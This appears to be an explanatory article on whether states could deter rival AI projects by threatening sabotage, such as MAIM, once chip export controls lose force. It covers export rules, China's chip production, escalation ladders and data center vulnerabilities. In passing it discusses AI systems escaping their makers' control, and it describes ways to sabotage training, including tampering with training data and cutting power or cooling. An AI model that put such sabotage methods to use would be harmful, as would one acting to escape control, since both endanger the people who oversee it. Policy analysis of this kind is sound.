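# Threatening to sabotage rival AI projects when chip exports no longer give leverage

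## What does it mean to threaten sabotage instead of withholding chips?

Threatening sabotage is a proposed way for one state to restrain another's work on artificial intelligence (AI). The first state warns its rival that it will disrupt any AI project it considers too dangerous. It could corrupt the project's software, knock a data center offline or, in the most extreme case, bomb the data center. The best-known version is mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) modelled on nuclear deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy*.

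Governments can already try to hold back a rival's AI projects by refusing to sell it chips, which is a quieter method than threatening sabotage. The most capable AI models need specialised chips, and a handful of companies in the United States and allied countries dominate their production. The United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since October 2022. But export bans hurt only countries that cannot make the chips themselves, and China is spending heavily to become able to. A threat of sabotage depends instead on being able to reach the rival's data centers, so it would still be available, at least in principle, once export bans no longer mattered.

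### Why chips give leverage

Training an AI model means adjusting billions of internal numbers, a little at a time, over an enormous quantity of text and other data. The arithmetic is simple, but there is so much of it that developers spread it over thousands of chips, which sit in a data center and work on one job for weeks or months. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, puts the number of chips that trained GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at about 25,000, and cites expert estimates that the number could reach the millions by 2030. Running a finished model for its users also takes chips. The usual word for this processing capacity is compute.

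Anthropic, an American AI developer that wants tighter controls on China, adds in its policy paper *2028* (2026) that a laboratory with more chips can run more experiments, and so finds more of the improvements that let it do more with each chip.

How much the chip supply matters is debatable, though. The Russian trade site ServerNews reports in *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* that a study by the Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank that favours tighter controls, puts the American advantage in training compute at about sixteen to one but the lag of the best Chinese models at only about six and a half months. IFP attributes much of this narrow gap to distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. So withholding chips probably slows a rival less than the chip count would suggest, at least while the rival can copy stronger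 models this way.

Export controls act on three kinds of goods. Controls on finished chips limit how much compute the rival can have this year. Controls on chipmaking tools limit what its factories can make for years afterwards. The most important of these tools are lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon with light, and China has no access to the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest circuits. Controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that sit beside the processor and supply it with data, can stop a country from assembling finished AI chips even if it makes plenty of processors. Janet Egan and Michelle Nie of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) think that lasting leverage comes from controlling the tools, since a ban on chips restricts only what China can acquire today (summarised in CNAS's *Sharper*, 2026).

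A chip supplier can use its position in three ways. It can deny chips to a rival, which leaves the rival with less compute and doesn't require anyone to agree to or believe anything. It can grant chips on conditions, such as accepting inspections or staying out of certain research. It can also revoke supply if the customer breaks those conditions. Revocation has limited force because chips already in a Chinese data center keep working whatever Washington decides. A cut-off mostly affects future deliveries and the compute that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad, which is the only supply that could be taken back overnight.

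### The tools of enforcement

The basic tool for withholding chips is the export licence. An exporter applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the arm of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, and BIS approves the application, refuses it or attaches terms. A January 2026 rule on the H200, a powerful but no longer leading chip from the American company Nvidia, shows what those terms can be. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half of what American customers received for domestic use, and exports could not reduce the production capacity available to those customers. Chinese buyers had to follow screening procedures, and a third party had to test the chips in the United States, which charged a 25 per cent tariff on them as they passed through. None of these terms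 required Chinese buyers to limit their AI research, which is the use of leverage that matters here.

A chip registry would record who owns each advanced chip and where it is, and would be updated at every sale. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to monitor shipments, keep inventories and verify that owners scrap their obsolete chips. They compare the chips to uranium, because controlling uranium helped states enforce rules and negotiate treaties. They also propose verifying each chip's location through an upgrade to its firmware (the low-level software built into the chip). For example, a trusted server could send the chip a query that only that chip can answer, and time the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be. If the reply arrives ten milliseconds after the server sends the query, the chip cannot be more than 1,500 kilometres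 away.

End-use checks concern what a customer does with the chips after delivery, and the United States has just greatly extended their reach. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 covers remote access, meaning the rental of computing power over the internet. Its stated purpose is to close a route around existing restrictions through data centers in third countries (BIS, 2026). Morrison Foerster's client note, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), gives the details. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides more than a set amount of compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is about 750 H100s or H200s, according to a TechCrunch calculation repeated in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access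 to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), far fewer than the 25,000 chips used in the GPT-4 run. (Analysts commonly use the H100, a chip from 2022, as a unit of compute.) The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is an American-owned company.

The control still applies after a chip is sold. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a foreign data center needs authorisation for chips it already owns if it later starts renting to Chinese customers above the threshold. Exporters must keep records of how the data center checks its customers' ownership. If the data center cannot or will not supply this information, the exporter must treat that as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping.

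Withholding chips works only if people obey the export rules, and many have not. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* also describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models, which suggest that their developers trained them on Blackwell chips. The US government has never let Nvidia sell that generation to China.

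### How much leverage remains over China

President Trump announced in December 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H200 chip, and BIS moved to case-by-case review of licence applications the next month. Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, reported in July that more buyers had licences but deliveries were still negligible. Sales then picked up, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors, without giving a reason, that the company was no longer shipping them and had included none in its revenue guidance.

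China's own import limits may be part of the answer. The US government had approved ten Chinese companies as buyers, and several large internet firms got about 10,000 H200s each, but some 600,000 more sat in Hong Kong because the Chinese government withheld permission for large-scale imports, as AsiaOne also reports. An H200 has about the same raw processing power as an H100, so the chips in Hong Kong would come to roughly an eighth of the 4.6 million H100-equivalents that IFP credits to China in 2026, according to ServerNews.

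Declining chips is odd for a country short of compute, but it means that a seller cannot gain leverage by attaching conditions to them. Eric Xu, who heads Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, explains the reasoning in ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*. He concedes that Chinese chips are slower than imported ones but says that their delivery is certain, and that his compatriots will not accept a future in which outsiders decide what China may have. Beijing could also be holding out for better chips, since the H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's current Rubin chips, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

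Withholding compute still gives the United States leverage. When the remote-access rule came out, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that it "sets everyone back in China", The Indian Express reported. Before the rule, IFP expected the compute that China rents abroad to grow from 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027, and China's total compute to grow from 4.6 million to 8.8 million. Rented compute would thus have supplied more than two fifths of the total growth. If BIS can enforce the rule, China will lose a large source of compute.

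China also has export leverage over the United States, so each new chip restriction risks retaliation. China dominates the supply of several minerals that American industry needs. It had suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but the suspension was due to expire in late November 2026. China's Commerce Ministry was already threatening countermeasures to the latest chip curbs, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*.

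### What China can make for itself

Chinese chips are worse than Nvidia's and there are far fewer of them. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's most powerful chip, the Ascend 950, delivers about half the performance of Nvidia's four-year-old H100, and expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's compute output in 2026. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, generously assumes that Huawei makes 800,000 chips in 2025, double the highest public estimate, then two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. It still finds Huawei's output falling from 5 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Anthropic cites the same 4 and 2 per cent, probably from the same analysis, so the two should not count as separate evidence. These ratios leave out Chinese chipmakers other than Huawei, which is the largest.

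Huawei expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion the year before, and Chinese factories can barely keep up with demand, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). Production is also slow. The AI Track's *Huawei Could Take 60% of China's AI Chip Market* cites a JP Morgan estimate that turning a blank wafer into a finished Ascend chip takes eight months, compared with about three for similar work at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips.

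Memory is the tightest constraint. The United States bars the three big makers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), Samsung, SK hynix and Micron, from selling it to China. No Chinese company can yet produce HBM in volume, though the memory maker CXMT has reportedly begun trial runs (Tom's Hardware, *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*, 2026). Lithography is the next constraint. China has no extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, and it still relies on foreign suppliers to service its older deep ultraviolet ones.

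When will China be able to do without? The forecasts are hard to line up, because they measure different things.

- SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a forecast from 2025 by a chip-industry research firm, is the most bullish on China. It has the country on track to make more than enough of the processors themselves for a large domestic demand, with advanced capacity at SMIC, China's main contract chipmaker, rising from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027. A processor without HBM is not yet an AI chip, however.
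- Analysts in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* look at market share. A share that high is quite compatible with a shortage, since Beijing is holding back the competition at the border.
- Epoch AI is the most sceptical. It sees Huawei's chips trailing Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030, and domestic HBM production growing too slowly to close the gap by then.

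None of them gives a year in which a foreign cut-off would stop making a difference, which is the definition of chip self-sufficiency that matters for leverage. China could reach that point without ever matching Nvidia, because it only needs enough chips for whatever it wants to build. That is a lower requirement, and perhaps a much lower one if the projects that worry its rivals need less than the whole industry's output.

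### How the leverage fades

IFP expected about 65 per cent of China's compute in 2027 to come from American-designed chips. Even without those chips, China would have around 3 million H100-equivalents, which would be of little use for outbuilding the United States but would run a great many copies of an existing model. The remaining stock could be smaller, since ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives two estimates of the current total, 2.7 and 2.8 million, both well under IFP's 4.6 million.

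A chip cut-off will probably fail to stop China from running models before it fails to stop China from training them. A developer can serve users from many separate groups of modest chips, and if one group breaks down, the others keep working. Training the largest models is harder because tens of thousands of chips have to work in step. In 2025 Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* judged that China's domestic chip supply was too small for frontier training, and that it was also scattered among many developers and prone to defects, which made big training runs much harder, though not impossible. Huawei's schedule follows the same order, with mass production of the Ascend 950PR starting in March 2026 and the training version, the 950DT, left until the last quarter of the year. Leverage through chipmaking tools should last longer than leverage over either running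 or training models, since China would have to build its own lithography industry to escape it.

AI models increasingly do AI research themselves, as Anthropic points out. A state that can run very many copies of a good model can set them to work on designing a better one. If its rivals fear that research most, withholding chips could stop giving them leverage over it while still giving them leverage over training.

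Withholding chips may reduce America's future leverage by pushing China to make its own, but the evidence is mixed. ServerNews attributes Beijing's push to move Chinese companies onto domestic chips to the 2025 American ban on the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip. Anthropic counters that China launched its big semiconductor programmes years before the controls, and IFP expects Beijing to prop up demand for domestic chips through procurement mandates whatever Washington does. Both organisations are arguing for controls, but the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong support their view, because Beijing turned away foreign supply when it was on offer. The controls may have hastened the push for self-sufficiency, but lifting them probably wouldn't end it.

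### The vocabulary of threats

A state with nothing to withhold can still try to deter a rival, which means persuading it not to start something. Deterrence by denial does this by making the attempt likely to fail. If one state can spoil a training run whenever it likes, its rival has little reason to pay for one. Deterrence by punishment leaves the attempt possible but threatens retaliation, as when a state warns that it will shut down its rival's power grid in response to a forbidden training run.

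Compellence means making a rival stop or undo something it is already doing. An ultimatum to switch off a data center that has been running for a month is compellence, and the rival can satisfy it only by visibly giving way. Any such demand also needs assurance, a promise the rival believes that it will be left alone if it complies, because a government that expects to be bombed anyway has no reason to switch anything off.

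A preventive attack aims to stop a threat that lies some way in the future, while a pre-emptive attack answers one that is about to happen. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of the early 1960s, when the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme before China had a bomb. Sabotage of an AI project would usually be preventive, because the saboteur would be acting on a forecast of what the project might become.

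Export controls fit into the same scheme. An outright ban is denial, and it works even if the rival believes nothing its opponent says. The threat to revoke a licence is a mild punishment, and the promise to keep selling to a customer who behaves is an assurance, which the customer has reason to trust because the seller wants the revenue. A buyer who rejects the terms of a sale goes without something it never had, whereas a state that defies a threat of sabotage stands to lose something it has built on its own soil, to an act it may well regard as war. That raises the stakes for both sides, but it is far from obvious that this makes the rival more likely to give in. Once China or any other rival can make enough chips for its own data centers, what could make it accept limits on its AI projects?

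## What do the proposals for deterring AI projects by sabotage say?

Fear of losing the project itself might deter a state when chip exports no longer give leverage. Under MAIM, a state that tries to dominate others through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt before it succeeds, regardless of who made its chips. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied to critics and clarified parts of the argument in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, published six months after *Superintelligence Strategy*. Others discuss similar threats for different reasons. Some want a worldwide halt to advanced AI and need a way to enforce it, and at least one American analyst wants Washington to work out its options in case China gets ahead.

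### The argument for MAIM

The argument starts from the advantage a state would gain if it alone had superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Hendrycks and Khoja imagine superhuman scientists and engineers inventing weapons faster than any rival could respond, perhaps including missile defences that would make other countries' nuclear arsenals useless. They think the speed of invention matters more than any particular weapon. An American promise to use such a system peacefully would not reassure Russia, and the United States would be no more inclined to trust the same promise from China.

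Rivals would also be in danger if the state lost control of the AI it had built. Hendrycks and Khoja worry most about an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research by themselves and design their own successors. Humans would supervise very little of this work, and a system that escaped its makers would threaten their allies as much as their enemies. The argument is fairly robust because it gives other governments a reason to stop the project whether or not they think anyone can control a superintelligence.

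Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two critics of MAIM, question whether one state would get so far ahead, pointing out that American and Chinese AI are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a country that automated its AI research first could turn a gap of months into an enormous one. Their evidence is mostly that the heads of AI companies expect something like this, which is weak because those people have an interest in saying so. Hendrycks and Khoja add that governments cannot stake their security on the companies being wrong. That is a reason to prepare for that outcome, but it is little evidence of how likely it is.

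Jacob Stokes, an analyst at CNAS, is more doubtful about the payoff. In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), he argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that matches humans across a wide variety of tasks, would not automatically make a country dominant. The country would still have to find valuable uses that cost less than the alternatives, and it would sometimes fail to find them. AGI is less capable than superintelligence, so his argument and the case for MAIM could both be right. But a government that shared his view would have less reason to attack a project that was only approaching human level.

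The next step in the argument is that AI projects are easy to spy on and disrupt. Advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings so large and hot that developers cannot easily put them underground. Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most AI laboratories as "remarkably lax". They also think powerful states could block the supply chains for the best AI hardware for months or years. A developer could fix some of these weaknesses, but doing so would take time and money that it needs to keep up with its competitors.

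Rivals will probably disable any AI project that frightens them enough if they have the means. A government that understands this has little reason to fund such a project, so the threat alone may deter it. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, which the MAIM authors published in TIME the week their paper came out, gives an example. If Beijing were about to reach a superintelligence that could improve itself, Washington might threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centers, and Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin would probably do the same if the United States were ahead.

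Game theory offers some support for the idea that states would resort to sabotage. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the race between the United States and China as a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would gain if neither did. When the two countries play only once, both choose sabotage, even though cooperation would bring the most economic growth. This result depends on the payoffs the modeller chose, so it shows that mutual sabotage is a coherent outcome but not that it is likely. It is also a gloomier outcome than the one MAIM's supporters hope for, in which the threat of sabotage is enough.

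### From spying to missiles

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible responses on an escalation ladder, an ordered list that runs from mild to severe:

1. Espionage. Intelligence agencies find out what the rival is building, where it is and how far along it has got.
2. Covert sabotage. Insiders tamper with the training data or the model, or hackers quietly degrade the training process so that the finished model disappoints. Training runs often disappoint anyway, which gives the saboteur some cover.
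3. Overt cyberattack. Hackers shut down a data center's cooling system or a nearby power plant, and the victim can see that somebody has done it.
4. Kinetic attack. Missiles or bombs destroy the data center. The authors think that states probably won't need to go this far.
5. Wider hostilities. The threatening state goes after things that have nothing to do with AI, or climbs the escalation ladders that already exist between hostile powers.

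Most of these threats are deterrence by denial, since the attacks would stop the project from working. Wider hostilities are deterrence by punishment, because they can hurt the target without affecting its AI. A state that could no longer reach its rival's data centers might still threaten other assets, but that would be an ordinary military threat.

Hendrycks and Khoja also want states to use the mild attacks to show that they are becoming more worried and are willing to go further. If the rival ignored the attacks, refused to negotiate and went on fortifying its project, other states could "justifiably consider sober next steps", a phrase broad enough to include missile strikes.

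Covert sabotage is not a very good way to send a message, though, because a developer whose model turns out badly may blame a software bug and start again. Hendrycks and Khoja reply, in effect, that a developer doesn't have to know who sabotaged its project to be deterred by the risk of sabotage. That is true, but the developer does have to suspect sabotage, and a perfect covert operation would give it no reason to.

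### Keeping the standoff stable

The ladder can prevent misunderstandings only if rivals know about it, so Hendrycks and colleagues want states to explain in advance how they would respond to a dangerous project. Otherwise, a rival might mistake a limited cyberattack for the beginning of a war. They don't insist that states announce exactly what would trigger a response, and Hendrycks and Khoja see some advantages in leaving this vague.

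States could also build their largest data centers far from cities, so that fewer people would die if somebody bombed one. Nuclear powers often put missile silos in remote places for a similar reason.

Hendrycks and colleagues also ask states not to protect their data centers too well. They draw on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences. A country that could block a retaliatory strike might feel free to strike first, so each side had an interest in the other remaining vulnerable. Similarly, if a government began burying its data centers, its rivals might conclude that it was preparing a bid for dominance and that they had to act before the work was finished.

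Inspections would help rivals distinguish a dangerous project from a data center that runs chatbots for the public. Human inspectors might leave with commercial or military secrets, so Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could do the inspecting. They would examine the code and activity on site and report only whether the project was keeping to the rules. States could go further and set up joint off-switches to stop a destabilising project without attacking it.

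With all of this in place, MAIM would look a lot like arms control. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the more stable forms include verification and enforcement, while minimal forms need no new treaty. They think fear of sabotage would push governments from the minimal forms towards the more stable ones, because states won't hurry to accept inspections without a strong reason. That would be a large change, since the minimal version requires little of intelligence agencies beyond what they already do, while the full version would let foreign inspectors, human or not, into the most sensitive laboratories in the world.

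### Does the standoff already exist?

Hendrycks and colleagues claim that AI powers are already in this standoff, because sabotage is relatively easy and any of them could suffer it. They also argue that these powers should preserve the standoff and make it safer. Someone could accept the first claim and reject the second. For example, an American general might agree that China could sabotage American data centers and conclude that the United States should bury them as soon as possible.

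The descriptive claim varies in strength. The paper says that MAIM already describes the situation of the AI superpowers, but a TIME article by the same writers that week predicted that it would "become the default regime". If the claim is only that large AI projects are vulnerable, it is quite plausible. There is little evidence for the stronger claim that governments know this and hold back because of it. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves report that most of the leading AI companies are planning for a recursion, which MAIM should discourage. The companies may not expect anyone to stop them, or they may think the danger of sabotage will arrive only later.

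Governments may be preparing in secret. Hendrycks and Khoja note that intelligence agencies and cyber commands routinely spy on rival technology and plan ways to disrupt it, even when the stakes are low. But a capability cannot deter a rival that doesn't know about it.

Critics of MAIM worry that a government might attack too early because of poor intelligence, or that a sudden advance might take everyone by surprise. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that any race to superintelligence carries these dangers, and that MAIM's escalation ladders and inspections would reduce them. This is a good answer if states would sabotage each other even without encouragement, but if they wouldn't, publicly threatening sabotage could create a new danger.

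Proponents also have to explain why the threat would be legitimate. Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at RAND, and his colleagues call such a threat "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say the same of an attempt to dominate the world through superintelligence, and regard sabotage as self-defence against it. They concede that most people do not yet see building superintelligence as a grave provocation, but expect norms to change as security officials come to understand the stakes. Until then, a government that attacked a rival's data center would struggle to persuade others that it was defending itself.

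### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

The name comes from mutual assured destruction (MAD), the situation in which each of two nuclear powers could still destroy the other after suffering a surprise attack. Each side refrains from attacking because it expects devastating retaliation, which would come only after deterrence had failed.

MAIM depends on stopping a project before it can do harm. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American efforts to prevent Iran from developing nuclear weapons, which is probably a better comparison than the Cold War. They call such sabotage pre-emption, though much of it would count as prevention.

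A nuclear power has to know who attacked it before it can retaliate, and it needs weapons that will survive the attack. A state planning sabotage needs neither, but it has to find the rival project, judge how dangerous it is and reach it in time. Because it acts on a forecast, it could misread the intelligence and sabotage a harmless project, whereas a country that has just suffered a nuclear attack has little doubt that it was attacked.

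MAIM also requires more restraint than MAD. Under MAD, both superpowers built enormous arsenals and deterred each other from using them, while MAIM is meant to deter states from building the dangerous system at all. But MAIM can withstand an occasional failure. A state could ignore the threat, lose a training run to sabotage and then back down, and the standoff would continue.

Hendrycks and Khoja complain that critics hold MAIM to the standards of retaliatory deterrence, and say they drew the parallel with MAD mainly to help explain the idea. This is a reasonable defence, but if MAIM works so differently from MAD, the fact that nuclear powers have avoided nuclear war for decades is little evidence that threatening sabotage would keep the peace.

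### Force in support of a global halt

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for the use of force two years before MAIM was named. In a 2023 article for TIME, he called for a worldwide ban on large AI training runs and said that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by air strike. He wanted force to uphold a ban that would also bind the countries enforcing it, whereas MAIM would use force to preserve a balance between powers that all continue to develop AI.

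MIRI, a nonprofit in Berkeley, expects superintelligence built in the near future to lead to human extinction by default. Two of its researchers, Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare four ways in which the world might respond to advanced AI. In the one they call Threat of Sabotage, countries keep their AI weak because they expect rivals to interfere with anything stronger. They treat MAIM as a version of this, and think it might come about by default if sabotage is easy enough. Their ratings of the risks in each scenario are as follows:

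| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated halt, with the means to enforce it | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| American national project that aims for dominance | High | Low | High | High |
| Private development with light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Two people who favour a halt made these judgements, and other analysts might fill in the table differently. But the table shows both the main drawback of sabotage and its appeal, which is that it could slow AI down without much cooperation between governments.

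Barnett and Scher think the arrangement could be stable only if countries can detect and stop a forbidden project faster than its builders can finish it. They call the time the builders need the "breakout time." For example, if a country needed two months to notice a rival's secret project and another month to disable it, the threat would fail against a rival that could reach a dangerous capability in ten weeks.

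Countries could improve their chances by watching each other more closely. They could also lengthen the breakout time by dismantling data centers or chip factories, much as the naval powers scrapped warships under the Washington treaty of 1922. If existing AI systems could already automate AI research, even this might not be enough, and countries might have to delete those systems and go back to weaker ones. Barnett and Scher admit that it would be hard to verify that anyone had done so.

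Deterrence by sabotage also requires a project to be secure enough that terrorists and criminals cannot steal its models, but open enough that rival governments can monitor and, if necessary, sabotage it. Barnett and Scher ask whether usable methods of sabotage might run out as each side repairs the weaknesses the other has exploited.

Barnett and Scher would not be satisfied with even a stable standoff. The United States and China might convince each other that neither was seeking military dominance, then rush to build superintelligence for the money and lose control of it. Barnett and Scher would therefore like to use the monitoring that a sabotage regime requires as a step towards an "Off Switch", their term for the technical and legal machinery for halting AI development everywhere.

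A multi-state version of MAIM would set up more of these mechanisms from the start. An international organisation would control most of the world's frontier compute in a small number of secure facilities and could cut off access to chips and models. Every member state would also have ways to halt dangerous work, from collective off-switches to unilateral intervention in an extreme case. Countries without leading AI companies, such as France and Britain, could form the first coalition and announce roughly what would make them intervene. Many more governments could then stop a project than in a standoff between the United States and China, but more could also make a mistake.

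### American options if China leads

Stokes published his report for American policymakers in August 2026. He assumes that AGI is imminent or already here, without trying to predict when it will arrive, and works through what happens as one country and then both acquire it. He recommends that Washington rehearse when and how it might intervene to prevent a Chinese AGI. CNAS lists this recommendation alongside diplomatic channels with China on AI, better ways to track progress towards AGI, and preparations to reverse-engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first.

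According to passages of the report quoted in TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, a country that fell behind could try to sabotage "the leading state's AGI systems" by infiltrating them physically or through a cyberattack. Stokes thinks cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. His reason, as reported by the Bulgarian news site Dir.bg, is that states already accept them to some extent as normal behaviour short of war. He puts missiles and bombs last, as the most dangerous option, and warns that bombing would cross a threshold that the United States and China have never crossed.

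This is much milder than the headlines. TechRadar's title makes bombing sound like the main recommendation, and Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, also put the strikes first. But at an online event about the report, Stokes did say that the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should examine scenarios for disrupting Chinese work on AGI, according to Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures*. The article adds that he wants Washington to start assessing what intelligence it would need to justify such measures.

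MAIM is a threat, so it works only if the rival knows in advance what will happen to it. Stokes' exercise would prepare an option, and the United States could keep the exercise and its conclusions secret from China. Stokes also warns that AGI might not arrive at a clear or observable moment, which would make it hard to tell when to intervene.

China's state media still took this as a threat. *Military strikes on China's data centers*, an opinion piece in Global Times, likened such talk to terrorism and expressed concern that the think tank's ideas might enter official policy. One newspaper's angry reaction doesn't show how the Chinese government would respond to a formal warning. But MAIM's supporters want states to discuss these responses openly to avoid misunderstandings, and this early attempt did not have a calming effect.

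### Could sabotage replace export leverage?

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes MAIM alongside chip controls, not as a replacement for them. The strategy has three parts. Deterrence, which includes MAIM, deals with rival superpowers. Nonproliferation, which includes chip controls, aims to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and rogue states. Competitiveness concerns a country's own economic and military strength. A TIME article by the same writers again recommends stronger export controls to keep computing power from "dangerous people". It also warns that Chinese competition could disrupt the West's advantage in chips, and recommends that the United States respond by designing and making more of its own.

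Using sabotage to make up for lost export leverage is therefore an application of their idea, and none of the main proposals argues for it outright. Stokes wants to combine preparing to intervene with keeping American technology from helping China's AI development. The multi-state version comes closest. It predicts that leverage over China's chip supply will erode as China produces more of its own chips, and gives this as one reason why treaties alone would be hard to enforce. But its goal is international control of compute, with sabotage as a last resort.

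A data center full of Huawei chips is as exposed to a missile as one full of Nvidia's, so threatening sabotage makes some sense when chip exports no longer give leverage. But a chip ban slows everything a rival does with AI, including its medical research and its chatbots. MAIM would threaten only the projects that could upset the balance of power and leave ordinary AI services alone. A government that wanted to hold back China's whole AI industry would have to threaten far more than that.

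Losing control of the chip supply would also make MAIM harder to maintain. Hendrycks and Khoja include chip location checks among the measures that could eventually supplement spying. An exporter can require these checks as a condition of sale, but a country that makes its own chips can refuse them. Its rivals would then have to rely mostly on espionage to find its data centers and work out what was going on inside them.

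## Could a state disable a rival's AI project, and for how long?

Finding a rival's data centers is probably easier than stopping its AI project. The biggest data centers are very hard to hide. They can also be put out of service for months. In March 2026, Iranian drones damaged commercial data centers in the Gulf so badly that their owner had still not restored them in late October. But an AI project's developers can carry on elsewhere if they have spare chips and a copy of their model. The length of the delay depends mostly on how fast they can replace what they lost, which gives an advantage to a country that makes its own chips.

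### Large sites and their weak points

AI developers concentrate their chips in a few very large sites. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* gives estimates for two in the United States. Anthropic and Amazon's Project Rainier in Indiana runs the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors and draws about 751 megawatts, while OpenAI and Oracle's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, draws about 295 megawatts. Outsiders have made similar estimates for eleven such sites in the United States and China, and intelligence agencies can presumably do at least as well.

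An attacker can stop the work by cutting off the chips' power or cooling. Each rack of AI servers draws between 30 and 250 kilowatts, and the denser racks produce so much heat that they need liquid cooling. If the power or the cooling fails, the operator has to shut the chips down until somebody repairs it. But the chips survive, so the delay lasts only as long as the repair.

Spying on a project may be even easier than disabling it. In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues thought that one undiscovered flaw in a phone or workplace messaging program would be enough to spy on most AI companies' projects. Developers may have tightened their security since then.

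*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) sets out these weaknesses more systematically. Clancy and Naugle work at the University of Maryland and at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory. They model AI as an instrument of national power, much like an air force. The model's smallest unit is a cabinet of AI servers, which needs certain quantities of chips, electricity and water. Cabinets make up data centers, which together provide the country's total compute. Skilled workers and training data limit what the country can do with that compute.

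The model is a diagram whose arrows show which quantities affect others. For example, if a country installs more chips, it needs more electricity, and its growth stalls if it doesn't add power supply in time. New sources of supply take different lengths of time to build. The country and its rival can each try to make any of the other's shortages worse.

An attack therefore does the most damage when it hits whatever the country is already short of. If a country has plenty of electricity but too few chips, losing a power plant might barely slow its AI project, while losing any chips would. The diagram contains no simulation, so for now it is mainly useful for identifying targets and can't be used to predict how long a country would take to recover. Clancy and Naugle also leave poisoned training data and tampering with the chip supply for later work.

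### What Iranian drones did to Amazon

Attacks on data centers in the Gulf provide some evidence about recovery. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American forces. On 1 March, Iranian drones struck two data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) owned by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. A third AWS site, in Bahrain, was also damaged. AWS attributed that damage to a drone that landed nearby, while Clancy and Naugle attribute it to debris from a drone that had been shot down.

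Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* reports that the Uptime Institute, which advises data center operators, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider, one of the few companies that rent out computing on the largest scale. AWS said the strikes damaged the buildings and cut the power, and that water from fire suppression did further damage, according to an Associated Press story in Fortune (2026).

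Iranian drone strikes on Amazon's data centers may have done fairly little damage to the servers themselves. *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu*, published by the Czech site Centrum.cz, describes an internal AWS document that Business Insider obtained. In the worst-hit building, 14 racks of servers were out of action and the attack had affected another five, a small part of what a large data center holds. The cooling had also failed and water had got in. This is a second-hand account of one moment, but it suggests that damage to the building mattered more than the loss of computers.

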